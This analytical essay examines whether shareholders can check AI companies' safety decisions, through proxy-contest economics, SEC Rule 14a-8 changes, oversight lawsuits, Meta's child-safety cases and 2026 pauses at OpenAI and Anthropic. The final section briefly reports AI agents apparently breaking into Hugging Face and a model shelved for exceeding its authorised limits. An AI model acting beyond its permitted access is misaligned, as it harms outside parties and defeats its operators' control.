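The hypothetical fund, with a $600 million position, a $15 million campaign and a 30% chance of success, would break even only if winning raised the company's value by 8.3%. At a $3 trillion company, that is $250 billion. If management made a decision that cost shareholders $200 billion, the fund would still expect to lose money by fighting it. This is true whether management lost the $200 billion by rushing out a model that ended in lawsuits or by holding back a profitable one.

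An 8.3% loss is equivalent to about an 8% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company's whole value, or a 15% chance of one that wipes out half of it. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that killed a million people would count for no more in this calculation than one that only bankrupted the company.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even loss | At a $3 trillion company |
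|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | $250 billion |
| Company repays the challenger if it wins | 5.8% | $175 billion |
| Chance of success is 10% | 25% | $750 billion |
| Campaign costs $1.8 million | 1% | $30 billion |
| Position is $5 billion | 1% | $30 billion |
| A controlling holder opposes the challenger | None is large enough | None is large enough |

In the last row, the chance of success is zero, so a contest would not be worthwhile however large the loss. Outside shareholders at Meta are in this position as long as Mark Zuckerberg supports the board.

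An index fund manager with 8% of the company holds $240 billion of its shares. Its clients would gain from a contest over any loss above $625 million. But the manager would receive about 0.4% of its clients' gain in future fees, so it would lose money on the contest unless the loss exceeded about $156 billion. Much of management's latitude at the largest companies comes from this difference in incentives between the people who own the shares and the firms that vote them.

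### What the formula leaves out

Management may have less latitude than this in practice. Three funds with $600 million each could share the cost of one campaign, which would reduce the break-even loss to $83 billion, though an alliance brings disclosure duties and may trigger a poison pill. The board might also settle. Challengers who settled in 2025 spent $700,000 on average. At that cost and with the same 30% chance, the break-even loss would be about $12 billion, provided the settlement led the company to change its policy, which one or two new directors may not achieve. Directors also fear the embarrassment of a contest, and a challenger may value the publicity.

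Other omissions make latitude larger. If the fund would pay 1% of its position to avoid the risk of holding so much of one stock, the contest costs it another $6 million and the break-even loss rises to $350 billion. Buying more shares can lower the break-even loss, but not below 3.3%, or $100 billion, because the cost of this risk grows with the position.

Investors also don't know how much a different policy would save. If they think a challenger has an even chance of being right about the danger, they will count half the loss it describes, and the original $250 billion becomes $500 billion. These figures illustrate the scale of the problem but can't predict a contest at a particular company.

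### Why AI leaves management more room

Investors can follow a company's revenue every quarter, but they can't watch its safety tests, and public documents don't help much. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* examined the risks that four large technology companies disclosed to investors and found that AI was only a small part of each list. Microsoft mentioned possible "reputational harm or liability", while Facebook said AI could make its user statistics inaccurate. Companies disclose more now than they did in 2021, but they still choose what to reveal.

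An August 2026 trial over children's safety at Meta illustrated the kind of evidence investors may miss. The head of Instagram had publicly promoted "Take a Break", a feature meant to protect teenagers, but an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. Meta denied the states' allegations. An investor judging Meta's safety record would have needed this evidence years earlier, and the same could be true of an AI company's test results.

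The harm from AI may also come late, or all at once. Suppose a policy of rapid releases adds 1% of the company's value in profit each year but carries a 3% annual chance of a disaster that destroys half the company. Shareholders lose 0.5% a year on average. Yet there is an 86% chance that no disaster happens in the first five years, in which case the company looks about 5% richer than it would have been under a cautious policy. A challenger would then be asking investors to vote out directors whose policy seemed to be succeeding. Investors would be much easier to persuade after a disaster, but new directors couldn't recover what the company had already lost.

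Too much caution is easier to notice than too much recklessness, because revenue lost to a delayed release appears in the next few quarters' results, while nobody sees a disaster that the delay prevented. Management therefore probably has more latitude to be reckless than to be careful, even though the formula is the same for both.

Elections are also slow compared with AI development. A pause in training may last only two weeks, as one did at OpenAI in August 2026, and no shareholder vote could influence a decision about such a short pause.

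### The share price and the need for money

Management may still avoid losses far smaller than $250 billion for other reasons, including, at least at smaller companies, fear of a contest for board seats. Fos's study of share prices suggests that investors take these contests seriously at smaller companies, but there is little sign that management at the very largest companies fears them.

The share price matters more directly because executives own so much stock. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and option awards, according to The Straits Times. An executive paid this way loses money if a dangerous release lowers the share price by bringing lawsuits or driving customers away.

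But pay in stock can also encourage risk. In March 2026 Meta filed a bonus plan that could pay each executive hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026). The executives receive the full amount only if Meta's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. In May 2026 it was $1.8 trillion, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). If the bonus is worth little unless the company grows enormously, an executive has less to lose from a failed gamble. Proxy Impact had a reason to present the plan unfavourably because it wanted Meta to tie pay to safety, but the plan does create this incentive.

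A company that needs money has to listen to the people who supply it, but one with plenty of cash can ignore both shareholders and lenders. SoftBank's conditions for investing in OpenAI, for example, probably had a stronger effect than any shareholder vote on AI so far. Lenders usually have less influence than shareholders, because a company that dislikes one lender's demands can borrow from another.

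### Protest votes and selling shares

Protest votes seem to have little effect at a controlled company. *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, lists support for Meta's directors in 2026 ranging from 82.7% for John Elkann to 99.1% for Charles Songhurst. Outside investors clearly preferred Songhurst, but Zuckerberg's votes alone were enough to elect both men. At a company without a controlling holder, the same opposition from outside investors would have been a far greater threat to a director's seat.

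Investors can sell their shares instead, but this hurts management only if the price falls. If they sell because they expect lawsuits, other investors may come to agree, and the price will then drop. If they sell because the company harms outsiders, buyers who don't mind the harm will pay nearly the same price, because the shares are worth as much to them as before. Selling also transfers the sellers' votes to less worried investors.

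Selling works better when investors have a safer company to buy. In 2021, Cihon, Schuett and Baum called the prospects for this mixed, because a few large companies dominated much of the industry but AI start-ups were booming. Stock market investors have had more choice since SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares in 2026, but they can't replace the board at either company. It is unclear whether selling has ever changed an AI company's safety policy.

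### Rule 14a-8 and the 2026 season

Shareholder proposals are a much cheaper way to pressure a board than a proxy contest. Under Rule 14a-8, a company has to print a qualifying proposal in its proxy statement, so the shareholder doesn't pay to send it to other shareholders. The company can leave a proposal out on certain grounds, for example if it concerns the company's ordinary business or has little economic relevance to it.

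A company that wants to exclude a shareholder proposal must notify the SEC. Companies also used to ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff agreed that the exclusion had a legal basis. Companies and shareholders generally treated the staff's answer as final, according to *Filling The Void* (2026) by the law firm A&O Shearman.

In November 2025 the staff stopped judging nearly all of these requests for the 2026 season. A company could still get a letter saying the staff did not object, but the staff relied entirely on the company's own statement that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion. A&O Shearman likens this to a rubber stamp. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped issuing even those letters, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies must still send their notices, but the staff will not respond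 to them.

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The share of proposals put to a vote that won a majority fell from 14% to 7%. A&O Shearman counted fewer proposals, 627, but reports a similar decline of 19%.

By A&O Shearman's count, 63.5% of shareholder proposals reached a vote, slightly more than the 60% in 2025, so companies did not exclude many more than before. But social proposals fell from 209 to 141, while governance proposals rose by about a fifth. Shareholders may have avoided subjects on which companies could easily exclude proposals. That would particularly affect AI proposals, most of which have concerned social issues.

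Shareholders can sue a company that excludes their proposals. They filed six such lawsuits in 2026, after almost none in the previous 50 years. Three ended in settlements, two were resolved largely in the companies' favor and one in the shareholder's favor. AT&T, for example, agreed to include a proposal on workforce diversity soon after several New York pension funds sued.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, cited the small number of lawsuits as evidence that the staff's review was unnecessary. He said the season "did not create the chaos that many feared", as quoted in *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The expense of suing may also explain why there were few lawsuits. A large pension fund can afford one, but an individual shareholder with a question about AI safety probably can't.

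### The proposal to repeal the rule

The SEC's main argument for repeal, in release 34-106383, is that Congress never gave it the authority to regulate shareholder proposals in this way, and that state law should decide. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC adds that the federal rule has discouraged states and companies from developing their own rules. It also cites the cost of responding to proposals and how few win a majority.

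The argument that the rule exceeds the SEC's authority is surprising because the rule has existed for nearly 85 years. A&O Shearman observes that if the argument is right, the rule has presumably exceeded that authority for much or all of that time. The firm calls the question complex and expects someone to take it to court.

The savings would be small. The SEC estimates them at $39.6 million a year for all companies combined, or about $49,000 per proposal, according to James McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026). Disney alone expected to spend about as much as that annual total on its 2024 contest. McRitchie, who had earlier sued Meta over harm to diversified investors, objects that the SEC put no value on the rule's benefits. He cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that shares rose by an extra 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. His criticism is fair, but it has little bearing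 on AI proposals, which have come nowhere near passing at the companies with the most advanced models.

Other critics worry about what would replace the rule. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" in which states compete for companies by weakening shareholders' rights. Boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote, so some could set the terms on which shareholders criticise them. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, warned in *Statement On Staff Legal Bulletin 14M* (2025) that a proposal left out of the proxy statement almost never reaches a vote.

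The SEC would also let companies vote shareholders' proxies on proposals that other shareholders circulate themselves. Suppose shareholders return the company's proxy card for 80 million shares, and holders of 5 million tick a box to withhold permission. The company could then vote the other 75 million against the proposal if its proxy statement had described the proposal and how the company planned to vote. Under the current rule, a company can't do this if the proposal's sponsor has sent its own materials to enough shareholders, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

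The comment period closed on 20 November 2026, and the SEC has not yet made a final decision. McRitchie wrote on 1 December that the SEC could vote before the 2027 season, while A&O Shearman thinks the repeal is unlikely to affect that season. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could delay the repeal further.

Most proposals don't bind the board, so repeal wouldn't take away any power to command management. But a vote on a proposal is a cheap way to measure shareholder opinion. A fund deciding whether to spend $15 million on a contest over AI risk can look at how many shareholders supported a similar proposal. Without that information, the fund would find it harder to estimate its chance of winning, and management would be less likely to learn that its investors are unhappy.

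### Lawsuits over failed oversight

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. Allen, the judge who decided both that case and Blasius, thought it was possibly the hardest kind of claim to win in company law. Shareholders have to show that the directors either made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for monitoring the company or set one up and knowingly ignored it.

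Such claims sometimes get past the first stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. Directors of an AI company who never asked about safety testing might face a similar claim.

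Directors who receive the test results and decide to take the risk are much safer from liability. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because the duty of oversight doesn't make directors liable for business risks that turn out badly. These oversight claims, known as Caremark claims, are therefore most useful when a company has broken the law. Stricter AI safety laws would give shareholders more grounds to sue and regulators more to enforce.

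Meta's directors faced one of these lawsuits in July 2025. Pension funds accused them of causing the company's $5 billion fine in 2019 by ignoring a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect users' privacy. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to the Greek news site LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*. A person familiar with the talks expected the directors' liability insurance to pay for the settlement.

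The prospect of testifying may have frightened the directors more than the money did. But the trial came six years after the fine and thirteen years after the agreement, so a lawsuit like this is a poor way to stop a dangerous model. It might encourage the next board to keep better records and ask more questions.

### Child safety at Meta

Over the years, Meta's shareholders have made several child-safety proposals, including one that asked the board for targets and figures showing whether children were becoming safer on its platforms (PRI, *Child safety online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). The proposals failed, although Proxy Impact, which helped to organise such proposals, says they won up to 59% of the votes outside management's control. In 2024, investors managing $3.6 trillion also wrote to Meta and named child protection as one of their main concerns.

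In March 2026 a New Mexico court imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading the public about safety. A day later, a California court found Meta and Google liable for addictive designs that harmed young people. At Meta's annual meeting that May, shareholders voted on whether the board should study linking executives' pay to child safety. Even after the two court defeats, most outside investors did not support the proposal, which won only 3.4% of the vote, or about 10% of the outside vote if Zuckerberg opposed it. They may have disliked this particular request, since earlier proposals on child safety had done far better.

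Meta settled three months later, in the second week of a trial brought by a coalition of states. It agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these restrictions. An independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and can talk directly to the states' attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states won far better access to information than shareholders got by asking for reports. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

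NPR reports a cost of $17 billion over ten years, but Meta put the total at about $18 billion, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). Meta's figure includes $5.3 billion tied to similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube.

Investors warned Meta about the danger and helped publicise it, but the states forced the change. It is unknown whether investor pressure influenced the decision to settle.

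Even $18 billion is only 1% of Meta's $1.8 trillion value in May. If Meta had no controlling founder, a loss would have to reach $150 billion to justify a contest by the hypothetical fund with a $600 million position. For an $18 billion loss to justify one, the fund would need a $5 billion position. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter despite a $9.89 billion legal charge, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2025 summary*.

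Shareholders could have lost much more. Behar (2026) points out in *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion* that the damages in the plaintiffs' own models ran into the trillions. A court might never have awarded that much, but even a small chance of it would have been a serious risk for a company worth $1.8 trillion.

### Pauses and a dropped pledge at OpenAI and Anthropic

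Management at OpenAI and Anthropic used its latitude in both directions in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge had been most valuable when a rival was equally advanced and stopping would be expensive, although a pause may achieve little if that rival carries on.

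OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents probably broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

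OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models after more incidents involving its agents, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The part investors played in any of these decisions is unknown. The companies said they paused because of safety problems, and investors had no formal power to order or prevent the pauses. Large investors may have expressed their views privately. Anthropic depended on private investors' money when it dropped its pledge, so it had a reason to care what they thought, but competition alone could explain the change.

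It is also unclear whether the pauses went against investors' interests. Another attack by OpenAI's agents could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, so an investor who cared only about money might have wanted a pause too. Releasing a nearly finished model that exceeded its instructions could likewise have cost investors more than shelving it, even though shelving it looks more expensive than a pause.

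Anthropic describes other cautious choices in its prospectus. It limited which users could access Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and it has not developed image or video generators, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic says it wanted to save computing power for research and safety. That may also have been good business, since the computing power could go into more profitable models.

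Shareholders who approve of these choices can't make them permanent. Management could start building image generators or release the next hacking model more widely without asking shareholders, just as it rewrote the policy on pauses.
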